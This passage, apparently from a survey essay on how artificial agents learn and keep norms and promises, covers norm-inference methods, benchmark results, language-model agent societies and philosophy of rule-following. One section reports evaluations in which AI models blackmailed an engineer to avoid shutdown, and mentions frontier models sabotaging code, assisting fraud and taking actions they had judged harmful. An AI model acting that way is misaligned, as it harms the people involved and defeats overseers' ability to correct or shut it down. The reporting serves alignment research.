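In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Six agents shared the three roles, and three of the agents knew the norms at the start. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably prevent this. Each obligation applied to just one role, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn it from. Agents also redrew their norms every 10 steps, and they abandoned a task if they stopped drawing its obligation partway through.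 An agent that gives an obligation a probability of 0.8 and needs 30 steps to fulfil it has to draw it three times running, which happens only about half the time. Newcomers then see fewer completed tasks, believe in the obligation less, and fulfil it even less often themselves. Agents that finished the tasks they started might avoid much of this decline.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learners together with no experienced agents. The learners converged on shared norms, but many of these had no function. One of the most common norms, that egalitarians should clean a dirty river, was useful and appeared in 8 of the 13 runs. In 6 runs, however, the agents came to believe that they must not move while facing east. An agent that happens to draw this rule stands still for a while, the others take its behaviour as evidence of the rule, and some of them start to comply. They do so because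 every agent is built to be averse to breaking norms it believes in, whether or not those norms are useful.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for medical norms in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, and tried to prevent this by having agents test rules in practice. Their simulation drew on records from a vertigo clinic. The agents learned two real protocols, one of which required doctors to use three particular diagnostic tests, without becoming confident in any of the made-up norms mixed in with them. But the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised violations, so the agents were no longer relying on observation alone.

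### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, also learn norms from agents that comply with them. Their observer has a library of plans that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, down to single actions. The observer uses this library to infer an agent's goal from the actions it observes, and generates every other plan that would have achieved the same goal.

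Suppose a driver goes from the station to the hospital by the ring road, although School Lane is shorter. The observer lists "don't use School Lane" as a possible prohibition and each thing the driver did on the way as a possible obligation. If another driver later takes School Lane, the observer permanently deletes the prohibition. It also deletes any obligation that a later driver skips.

Oren and Meneguzzi's first version works only if nobody breaks the rules, since a single offender could erase a real prohibition. Their second version counts the evidence for and against each norm and keeps those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. They mention, without giving figures, an unpublished trial on a simulated road network. A newcomer identified the norms when all the other drivers complied, but inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few trips. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement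 Learning Agent* (2026) lists plan recognition alongside Bayesian methods and data mining as ways of identifying norms.

The observer can't tell whether drivers avoid School Lane because of a rule or because of its potholes. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner estimates how much a driver would gain from each action, so it can allow for the potholes, but only if it knows about them. Other people's reactions would help either learner. If drivers sound their horns at anyone who turns into School Lane, potholes are probably not the whole explanation.

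### Newcomers that can see sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms when they see both behaviour and sanctions. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or clothing shop, where six to ten agents in total are running errands. The place has one hidden norm from a set of 50. The norms are arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door, so that models can't rely on what they already know. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everybody can see.

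The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its current belief as it goes. It then uses its final written belief to run new errands, which it has to do without breaking the norm. The table shows how often different newcomers completed their errands with no violations in the layout where they had learned the norm.

| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
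| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Networks trained by trial and reward, one million steps per norm | 8.0% and 12.7% |
| Best human attempt at each of 25 norms | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once the norm was in words, so its main difficulty was inferring it. The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without being sanctioned, but revised this belief only after its own move was sanctioned. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method would have discarded the belief after the first unsanctioned move.

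These models therefore make the opposite mistake to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which read too much into what others did. They may also be harder to mislead with accidental regularities. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an extra, irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its success rate fell on two of the eight norms.

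Training a small model to choose permitted actions and judge those of other agents raised its score on unseen norms only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. A combination of methods might do better. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested that language models could supply the initial probabilities of norms. A separate program could then use Bayes's rule to update those probabilities from what the newcomer sees, so that 173 counterexamples to a norm would make it less probable.

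### Why store the rules as symbols

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that without a symbolic, language-like structure, norms would be hard to combine, generalise, communicate and argue about. A car with the rule "side-road cars wait" can apply it at a junction it has never seen, combine it with a rule about ambulances, or send it to a newcomer in one short message. Two cars can also argue about whether a farm track counts as a side road.

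Their own agents never exchange rules or argue, so the experiments don't test this part of the case. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, tested some of it with agents that decide whether a phone should ring. They write each norm as a commitment with a debtor and a creditor:

Commitment(callee, caller, the caller is family, the phone rings)

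Each agent starts with no rules. When a call comes in, the agent generates random rules that fit the situation, such as "if the call is urgent, ring". After each decision, it updates its estimate of the value of the rules behind that decision, as in the yielding game but with a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.5. It also creates new rules from the ones that predict payoffs most accurately, by swapping conditions between two rules or adding or dropping a condition. It keeps at most 30 rules, and the ones it discards are mostly poor.

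Some agents can also explain themselves. If Alice's phone rings during a meeting, her agent can tell the others that it rings for urgent calls and for family. Bob's agent evaluates these reasons using its own estimates, and doesn't sanction her if it would have made the same choice. In a society where agents care equally about everyone's payoff, the results were as follows:

| Agents | Average payoff score | Actions that others saw as compliant |
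|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.68 | 27% |
| Evolved rules | 1.21 | 56% |
| Evolved rules and explanations | 1.94 | 89% |

Part of the benefit of explaining was built into the payoffs. Somebody in a library loses 1 when a phone rings, but gains 1 if she accepts the explanation, so it is not surprising that the agents that explained themselves settled on the rule "always ring". People might accept that a call was urgent and still be annoyed by the noise. When agents cared only about their own payoffs, explanations did not change which norms emerged.

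Agrawal and colleagues also compared their agents with an earlier design called Poros, which has no stated norms and predicts the payoff of each action from past data. Both kinds of agent did about equally well, but the agents with explicit rules made decisions about 50 times faster, and people could inspect their rules. Poros slows down as its store of past data grows, so this result may not contradict the usual view that explicit rules are slower. A trained network that keeps no such store might be as fast as the rules.

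### From deliberation to routine

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede that some practices and rituals are better held as habits or skills than as symbols. Agents can learn these habits and skills without a model. Even when an agent has a rule to check its behaviour against, learning a habit that satisfies the rule may be more efficient than planning each action from scratch.

Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto and others designed agents that move from deliberating about a norm to following it automatically, a change they call internalisation. *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2015) describes one such design, EMIL-I-A. When the agent recognises a norm, it forms the beliefs that the norm exists, that the norm applies to it, and that others enforce the norm. At first, the agent complies only if the risk of punishment seems high enough.

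It also keeps a score between 0 and 1 for how prominent the norm is in its group. Various cues raise or lower this score:

| Cue | Weight | Example at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 | It stops, or drives through |
| Others comply | +0.33 | Other cars stop |
| Others break the norm unpunished | −0.66 | Cars drive through and nobody reacts |
| Punishment without explanation | +0.33 | Somebody blocks the offender's way |
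| Punishment with explanation | +0.99 | A police officer fines the driver and explains why |
| Somebody states the norm | +0.99 | A passenger says "it's red" |

Once the score reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, the agent internalises the norm and stops weighing costs and benefits. It keeps updating the score, and if the score falls to 0 and a rival norm becomes more prominent, it goes back to deliberating. A sufficiently urgent event, such as an ambulance with its siren on, can also override an internalised norm. Singh conjectured that a group's commitments become implicit as its dealings become routine, and internalisation is a similar process within one agent. But an internalised rule remains in the agent's memory, where the agent can compare it with others, unlike a rule that consolidation has moved into a language model's weights.

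Villatoro and colleagues tested the design in a simulated network where 50 agents provide services to one another. One norm was to share with anyone who asks, and another was to share only when the provider could maintain high quality. When the researchers abruptly limited how many clients a provider could serve well, the agents gave up the first norm and internalised the second. If no agent knew the norms at the start, no agent ever recognised them, because nobody stated them. Five agents who knew the norms were enough for the others to recognise them.

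More transactions succeeded in populations with more EMIL-I-A agents. The other agents learned only from their own payoffs and never shared or punished anyone. They also couldn't recognise norms, so the comparison doesn't show how much internalisation itself contributed. A better test would compare EMIL-I-A with an otherwise identical agent that always deliberates.

The agents also handled emergencies well as long as these were rare. When one car drives through a red light to make way for an ambulance, the others count this as an unpunished violation, and the norm's score falls. Near a busy hospital, the cars might gradually lose the habit of stopping at red lights. They could avoid this by recording the reason for each violation.

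Villatoro and colleagues expected internalisation to save time, but acknowledge that their experiments do not show this. The agent no longer weighs the costs and benefits of an internalised norm, but it still has to watch its neighbours and update the norm's score at every step.

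## Language-model agents: rules in text and habits in weights

An agent built on a language model can hold a rule as a sentence it has just read or as a habit from training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, a program that writes the model's prompts, calls tools and tracks the task. The harness can keep rules and promises as text and put them into a prompt when the model needs them. The habits lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training can also move a rule from the text into the weights, a step that Villatoro and colleagues' agents could not take.

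### A theory with both kinds of norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, built an account of human conduct around this division. They model a person as if she had a language model in her head and decided what to do by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like her does in a situation like this one. Nothing in the theory maximises a reward, whereas the cars in the yielding game do.

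Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule in language that their whole community shares, as they can with laws and proverbs. People cannot state an implicit norm precisely, but they largely agree on whether a given case breaks it. Most people can tell when a stranger is standing too close, for example, though they would disagree about the correct distance. Both kinds of norm often cover the same act. A court convicts a purse snatcher by reasoning from a statute, and bystanders who have never read the statute try to stop him.

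Explicit rules and implicit norms can also conflict. A sign may set a limit of 65 miles per hour on a road where everybody drives at 75. A driver might obey the sign one day and follow the traffic the next, or speed up because somebody honks. When the two conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow implicit norms in private, where nobody can impose a sanction, and laws where the state enforces them.

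Unlike Singh's implicit commitments, which no agent represents, an implicit norm in this theory has a definite location, in the weights.

Suppose that on Tuesday an agent promises a colleague, Priya, to send her a report by Friday, and stores a note of the promise. On Leibo and colleagues' model, Friday goes like this:

1. The agent observes that it is Friday morning and that three invoices have arrived.
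2. It turns this observation into a query and retrieves the stored memory most similar to the query.
3. It puts the observation and the memory into one prompt, and the network completes the question "What does the agent do next?"
4. It carries out the answer and stores a record of the episode.

In symbols, with M for the set of memories, S for a measure of similarity and p for the network,

retrieved memory = the m in M with the highest S(m, query)

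action ~ p(action | observation, retrieved memory).

The promise can influence the action only if it is in the prompt. If a query about invoices retrieves only old invoices, the agent will break its promise to Priya even though the promise is perfectly recorded. Leibo and colleagues call explicit norms fragile for this reason.

Their example is Alice, who likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. If she recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but she would recall it in far more situations. Bob's request resembles a commitment, which concerns particular people on a particular occasion, and the prohibition resembles a norm. If the choice were between the apple and a plate, Alice would not need a memory that plates are inedible, because her weights already encode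 that.

### Deleting the promise

When an agent retrieves the same information often enough, its network may absorb it through a process called consolidation, so that the information affects behaviour without being recalled. Leibo and colleagues associate consolidation in people with the hippocampus replaying recent experience to the neocortex during sleep. Developers can imitate it in software by further training (fine-tuning) the network on records of what the agent retrieved and did.

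Leibo and colleagues describe a "virtual lesion" that distinguishes the two states by deleting the memory and observing the agent's behaviour. If the memory is deleted before consolidation, the information stops having any effect, but if it is deleted afterwards, the information continues to guide what the agent does.

If the theory is right, the agent that promised Priya a report should respond as follows:

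| What the researcher deletes | What happens on Friday | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated note | The report goes out | Deleting a note does no general damage |
| The promise, made once | No report | The agent held the promise in memory |
| All notes about the report, after a year of weekly reports and fine-tuning on them | The report goes out | The habit is in the weights |
| The promise, but not a copy in the calendar | The report goes out | Nothing about the weights |

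The last row poses a practical problem, because an office agent leaves traces of a promise in emails, calendars and task lists, and Priya may send a reminder. The researcher would have to remove all of these, and should also run the test on an agent that never made the promise, to see whether it sends the report anyway.

In the third row, the agent has kept the habit but may have lost the commitment. Suppose Priya changed teams in the spring and told the agent to stop. If that message was among the deleted notes, or if fine-tuning on fifty Friday reports outweighs it, the agent will keep sending them. It would be better to train the general norm, "do what you promised unless the person releases you", into the weights and keep each promise in text, where Priya can cancel it. Deleting the note about the Friday report would then stop the report without making the agent less reliable about promises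 it can still recall.

Researchers can also edit a memory instead of deleting it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define sensitivity to convention. An agent is sensitive to convention if replacing a larger fraction of its relevant memories of one action with memories of another makes the second action more probable. A similar edit to the note about Priya would change "Friday" to "Thursday". If the report then arrived on Thursday, the researcher would know that the agent was using the note's content, not merely treating the note as a cue to do something about reports.

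The theory conflates where a norm is stored with whether the agent can state it. Leibo and colleagues themselves point out that people can name the capital of France long after forgetting how they learned it. A language model with an empty memory can likewise recite the rule about stop signs. The deletion test therefore shows where a norm is stored, but not whether the agent can put it into words. Constitutional AI fits both the explicit and implicit categories, because developers write principles in plain language and then train a model to follow them. Leibo and colleagues class it as a method for implicit norms because it changes the weights.

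The language models that Li and colleagues tested learned little from what happened to others, which is evidence against one of the theory's predictions. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will pick up a group's norms by seeing its members sanction one another, because a sanction informs everyone who witnesses it. People may still learn this way, but then these models are poorer stand-ins for people than the theory assumes.

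### Rules kept as text

Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, gave each agent in a simulated café its own written store of norms. An entry has five parts, for example

("no smoking indoors", 90, ought, active, valid).

The number rates the norm's importance from 1 to 100. "Ought" marks it as a rule about what people should do rather than a description of what they usually do. The last two parts are switches that determine whether the agent takes the norm into account.

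An agent that sees someone break one of its norms may start a conversation about it. Afterwards, the other agent's language model extracts any norm from what they said and checks that it matches the conversation, is not already in the store, has the right type, and doesn't contradict a norm the agent already holds. A norm that passes becomes active. Agents can also extract norms from their thoughts about what they observe. When the total importance of an agent's norms exceeds a threshold, the agent merges specific norms into more general ones and deactivates the originals.

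The harness includes the active norms in the prompt twice, once when the agent plans its day and again when it turns the plan into actions. Ren and colleagues added the second check because an agent may acquire a norm after making its plan.

Three of the ten agents started with norms and were keen to spread them. The others had only preferences, and some liked to smoke or talk loudly in public. In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public" by the end of the second simulated day. Conflicts rose at first, as the agents discovered their differences, and then almost disappeared. A norm of tipping after meals took longer to spread, perhaps because failing to tip causes less open conflict.

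One agent, Carlos, was a seasoned smoker. At 9:00 on the first day, another agent told him about the harm of smoking indoors, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he lit another. A second agent told him that the café prohibited smoking, and at 9:17 the norm passed his checks and he stored it. The next day he didn't smoke indoors, and he reminded someone else of the rule.

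Switching off that one entry would be an easy way to run the deletion test on Carlos, but he might still refrain from smoking. His agent ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data surely included many smoking bans. An arbitrary norm, such as NormGym's rule about queuing in a zigzag, would give a clearer result.

Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed a similar store in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* but did not build it. They chose text because fine-tuning gives an agent a fixed set of norms, while the norms around it keep changing. An agent that wrote down new norms would not need retraining for each one.

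In one example, a child under three asks a robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie asks a language model trained on childcare whether fetching them would violate any norm. The model identifies two violations and suggests getting the mother's consent and bringing safety scissors instead. Rosie then stores the specific norms for next time, which moves them from weights into text, the reverse of consolidation.

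The two accounts also disagree about which form is faster. Savarimuthu and colleagues treat the agent's own memory as the quick route for familiar norms and consulting the language model as the slow one. In Leibo and colleagues' account, habits in the weights take effect at once, while memories take time to retrieve. Both could be right about their own systems. Looking up a stored answer takes less computation than calling a large model, but if the model is going to produce the action anyway, a habit in its weights makes the lookup unnecessary.

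*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects to both designs. It grants that explicit stores may help with alignment, but argues that experiments with them study norms that the researchers put in, rather than norms that groups of language models produce. Ren and colleagues did see one norm that no agent had started with, "maintain a healthy environment", but they had designed the store, the checks and the agents who campaigned. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which populations of language models settle on shared conventions without any of these.

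### Strategies handed down in sentences

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, specified less in advance and let agents write their own rules. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one agent in the pair may give up some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a generous agent can benefit only if later partners reward its reputation. A donor sees what share its partner gave in the previous round, and what that partner's own partner had given before that, up to three steps back.

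Before playing, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence, which the harness includes in every prompt that asks for a donation. After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

If every agent always donated everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. Cooperation grew over the generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes rose and then collapsed. In sample GPT-4o strategies, the opening donation fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth. In sample Claude strategies, it rose from 40% to 62%, and the later strategy also cut donations to partners who had recently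 given less than 24%.

Small differences in how much agents gave at the start seem to have mattered. In Claude's three successful runs, first-generation agents gave between 50% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, though Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is one.

The weights never changed during these runs, so new agents could learn from old ones only through text. Yet the three models received the same instructions and behaved differently by the end. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that Claude may tend to make inherited strategies more generous when it rewrites them, and that GPT-4o may do so less. To confirm this, they would need to test new strategies against a fixed population. If they are right, a habit in the weights influenced what the agents wrote, and a designer who read only the text would miss it.

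When the agents could also spend resources to punish a partner, Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and did somewhat better than before. Both models again had the same written option.

### Did the agents adopt cooperation?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, asked whether language models that cooperate alongside cooperative partners keep cooperating without them. Ten agents played a public-goods game for ten rounds. In each round, each agent chose what share of its tokens to put into a common pool. The pool was then tripled and divided equally among all ten, so each token contributed produced three for the group but returned only 0.3 to its contributor.

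In some groups of ten, one or two members were simple bots that always contributed everything. Without bots, contributions fell by about three percentage points per round. Adding one bot almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slowly.

In an eleventh round, each agent played a single game with nine strangers, no bots and no history, and kept only its latest summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with bots contributed no more than those that hadn't, except that GPT-4.1 gave more if it had played with two bots in a group where everyone could see who contributed what. Contributions depended mainly on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

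Hu and colleagues fairly conclude that the bots elicited cooperation without the agents internalising it, but this result was almost inevitable. The experiment did not change the weights, and the last round removed nearly all the text, so it worked like the deletion test on a memory that had never been consolidated. The game also changed, and someone who contributes because others do has less reason to contribute to strangers she will meet only once. The researchers could test whether the agents had adopted a norm in text by letting them write down what group members owe one another and take that note into the new game.

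Hu and colleagues also argue that the bots made the other agents less willing to cooperate. They split each agent's contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + error in predicting it + willingness

Willingness is the agent's contribution minus what it predicts the others will give. If the others give 60%, and an agent predicts 55% and gives 50%, its prediction error and its willingness are both −5 points. With two bots in the group, measured willingness fell by about 4 points.

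But the bots lower this measure even if no agent changes how much it gives. Suppose every language-model agent gives 50% and predicts the others correctly. Without bots, the others average 50% and willingness is zero. With two bots among an agent's nine partners, their average rises to 61%. The agent still gives 50%, so its willingness falls to −11 points. The measured fall could therefore come entirely from how willingness is calculated.

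### Training on reasons and training on cases

If text alone doesn't make cooperation last, developers can change a model's weights by training it on many examples of good behaviour or teaching it the reasons behind that behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

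Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses to similar scenarios reduced blackmail from 22% to 15% on one test. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. This is the clearest evidence that reasons helped, since the two training sets differed mainly in the deliberation.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model explains why some options are better than others. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Training on the test-like cases improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. This comparison is harder to interpret because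 the advice differed from the test-like cases in more than the reasons it gave. For example, the model was advising somebody else, and the situations were less like the test.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic also changed other things between those models, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to teaching reasons.

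The result complicates a claim by Leibo and colleagues (2026) that "repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection". On their view, a sound argument is no more likely than an unsound one to shift what is in the weights. Kutasov and colleagues used repetition, but they repeated reflection, which carried over to new situations better than repeated cases did. The original misbehaviour may also have come from repetition, since Anthropic traces it mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, as Ars Technica (2026) reported in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

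Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since training on reasons can generalise better than training on cases and still not generalise well. A model that has stopped blackmailing people in one set of stories may still misbehave in other ways. In July 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog had already published four case studies of misconduct by frontier models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

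Kutasov and colleagues did not study promises, but their approach suggests comparing an agent trained on thousands of reports delivered by Friday with one trained on explanations of why a colleague waiting for a report needs to be able to count on it. The second agent might be more likely to warn Priya on Wednesday that the report will be late, which examples of punctual delivery would not teach.

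### Stating a norm and keeping it

An agent that can explain why promises matter may still break one. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a model often judged an action harmful when asked about it separately, yet took that action when given the chance.

Wei and colleagues' office-chat experiment comes closer to ordinary promises. Even when given a ledger of promises and the rule about who may release someone from a promise, some models got most cases wrong while others got most right. Since all the models had the rule in writing, the difference came from how each model applied it.

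In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely broke a norm that somebody had told it. A strong model can evidently follow a simple, unfamiliar rule once it has been told the rule. Violations seem likely to be more common where a rule is hard to apply or conflicts with something else in the situation.

An agent sometimes states a rule it cannot follow. One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies in the donor game included a promise to raise donations by 7 points in the final 14% of rounds. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so the clause never took effect, though it would have looked sensible to a reader.

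An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can be equally misleading. Leibo and colleagues cite epilepsy patients who had undergone surgery to disconnect the hemispheres of the brain. When experimenters prompted an action through the right hemisphere, the left hemisphere, which handles speech, confidently invented a reason for it. If an agent's habit of sending reports is in its weights and Priya asks why it sent a particular one, it might cite a promise because people usually give that kind of reason. A better check would be to delete the note of the promise and see whether the agent still sends reports.

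The remedy depends on why the agent failed. If it did not recall the promise while handling the invoices, the harness can add the promise to Friday's prompt automatically, much as Ren and colleagues' design supplies the active norms before every action. If the agent read the promise and did something else, a reminder may not be enough, and its developers may have to change the weights.

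## How to tell whether a commitment exists and whether an agent represents it

To find out where an office agent stores a promise, a researcher can delete its notes and watch what it does. This test doesn't work on a car trained by self-play, because the car has no notes. It also isn't obvious that the car has any commitment, since it may just have a habit of slowing down near junctions.

### Can a habit be a commitment?

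Someone who doubts that a habit of yielding is a commitment can argue as follows:

- An agent can breach a commitment.
- A breach needs a standard that is distinct from what agents usually do.
- A mere habit supplies no such standard, because it consists of what agents usually do.
- A mere habit is therefore not a commitment.

In 1993, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who founded a series of workshops on norms in computer science, complained that specifications usually just rule out illegal behaviour, when a designer needs to say what should happen if it occurs. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen quote the complaint in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005).

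The Tartu cars illustrate the second premise. In most of their 63 encounters, the car on the main road gave way. If usual behaviour set the standard, a side-road car that waited at its stop line would be breaking it. Most drivers could also never break such a standard, because rolling through stop signs would become correct as soon as most of them did it.

The usual reply is that the standard can lie in how others react. Suppose that eight out of ten side-road cars push in, and that main-road drivers sound their horns at every one that does. Pushing in is then the usual behaviour, but waiting is the standard because the other drivers regularly object when a car doesn't wait.

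The logician Alan Ross Anderson gave an early formal version of this idea. In simplified form, it is

O(p) = □(¬p → S),

which means that p is obligatory if failing to do p necessarily brings the sanction S. People objected that many violations go unpunished. Anderson answered that S only means that something bad has happened or that a violation has occurred. This saves the formula, but it no longer explains what a violation is. A better repair is to consider how members of the group would tend to react if they noticed. A car that rolls through a stop sign at three in the morning, with nobody about, has still done something that would draw horns in daylight.

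Reactions can also be mistaken. A driver may sound his horn at a car that had the right of way, but if every act that draws a horn counted as a breach, sounding it could never be a mistake. Groups correct mistaken reactions by reacting to them in turn, as when a passenger tells the driver to calm down or a court throws out a fine. In Singh's definition, the group to which debtor and creditor belong is responsible for settling such disputes.

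People who study animals disagree about whether reactions to a violation are enough to show that a norm exists. *The emergence of human prosociality* treats rules such as "subordinates don't take food from dominants" as products of individual learning and fear of retaliation, neither binding nor general. In the one experiment on third-party punishment that it describes, dominant chimpanzees retaliated when their own food was stolen but did not punish a thief who took another chimpanzee's food, even a relative's. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that compliance and enforcement together are sufficient for implicit norms, even if the enforcers don't represent the behaviour as typical of their group. In her account, only explicit norms require language.

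The chimpanzee experiment suggests looking for machines that respond to violations that did not affect them. Horns from cars that were never in danger would be better evidence that a group supports the commitment than a horn from the car that had to brake, which may be only retaliation.

### Conforming to a rule and following one

A falling piece of chalk conforms to the law of gravity without following it. An agent follows a rule only if its behaviour both fits the rule and depends on it in some way, and philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of dependence is required.

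Wilfrid Sellars described cases in between, such as a clock, which ought to strike on the hour. The clock can't act, so it makes no sense to tell it what to do, but it can strike incorrectly, which has no equivalent for a falling piece of chalk. Sellars called such standards rules of criticism, as opposed to rules of action. We can criticise the hard-wired car in the same way for failing to stop, but the rule of action applies to the people who build and maintain it.

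Sellars also described behaviour that shows a pattern because training reinforced what fitted it and discouraged what didn't, without the agent intending it. Children learn much of their language this way. A trained car fits this description fairly well if other drivers rewarded it for waiting and objected when it pushed in. It fits less well if it waits only because pushing in led to crashes, since nobody was teaching it the pattern.

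The view that only an agent that holds a stated rule can follow it leads to a regress. Suppose the rule-holding car has the rule "give way to any car waiting on the right". The rule doesn't define waiting, so the car's engineers add that a car is waiting if it is within two metres of the line and moving slower than walking pace. The car then has to determine where the line is when snow covers half of it. If applying a rule correctly always took a further rule, the car would never brake. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it.

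Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), built on this passage to argue that stated rules rest on norms implicit in practice. McCullagh disputes Brandom's reading of Wittgenstein, but the argument can be judged on its own. It shows that the rule-holding car depends on things that none of its rules state. However, those things need not be norms, because an engineer can end the regress with a circuit that responds to painted lines.

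To get from unstated mechanisms to unstated norms, Brandom also needs the premise that regularities don't determine rules, because any finite record of behaviour fits endlessly many rules. If the Tartu encounters fit "the car nearer the junction goes first", they might equally fit "the car nearer the junction goes first, except in snow". Brandom holds that people settle which acts are correct by treating some as correct and others as mistakes. Drivers' horns narrow the choice of rule in a way that yielding alone doesn't, because they show which departures other drivers object to, even though a sceptic can reply that a finite record of horns also fits endlessly many rules.

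In the same 2005 SSAISB volume, Rodger Kibble applied Brandom's approach to software agents. He dealt mostly with assertions, which commit an agent to defending what it asserted if another agent challenges it. An agent has such a commitment if and only if the group's norms entitle another agent to hold it to account. Each agent keeps a scoreboard of the commitments that others acknowledge and the ones it attributes to them. A commitment can therefore appear on a creditor's scoreboard even if the debtor has no notion of commitment. Kibble warns that sanctions such as ridicule and ostracism, which affect people, would not by themselves affect artificial agents.

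### Three behavioural tests

Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge, in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose looking for norms in what groups do before asking what goes on inside their members. They build on animal research by Evan Westra and colleagues, who in 2024 defined a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) argue for starting with behaviour because researchers disagree about which mental capacities produce human norms, and so can't use those capacities to decide whether chimpanzees have norms.

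For Anagnou and Salge, social maintenance requires agents that can influence one another, have something at stake, and can affect one another's stakes by reward or punishment. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when others threaten that thing. Language-model agents may apologise after a sanction and then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions change only the apologies, they don't threaten anything the agent has a stake in.

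They also require that similar communities could have settled on something else. This leads to three tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Checks whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike | There is nothing to explain |
| Social maintenance | Removes the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes, and checks whether the regularity disappears | The environment may produce the regularity, unless the same community maintained it earlier |
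| Multiple equilibria | Runs the system many times from similar starting conditions, and checks whether the outcomes differ | The structure of the interaction forces one outcome |

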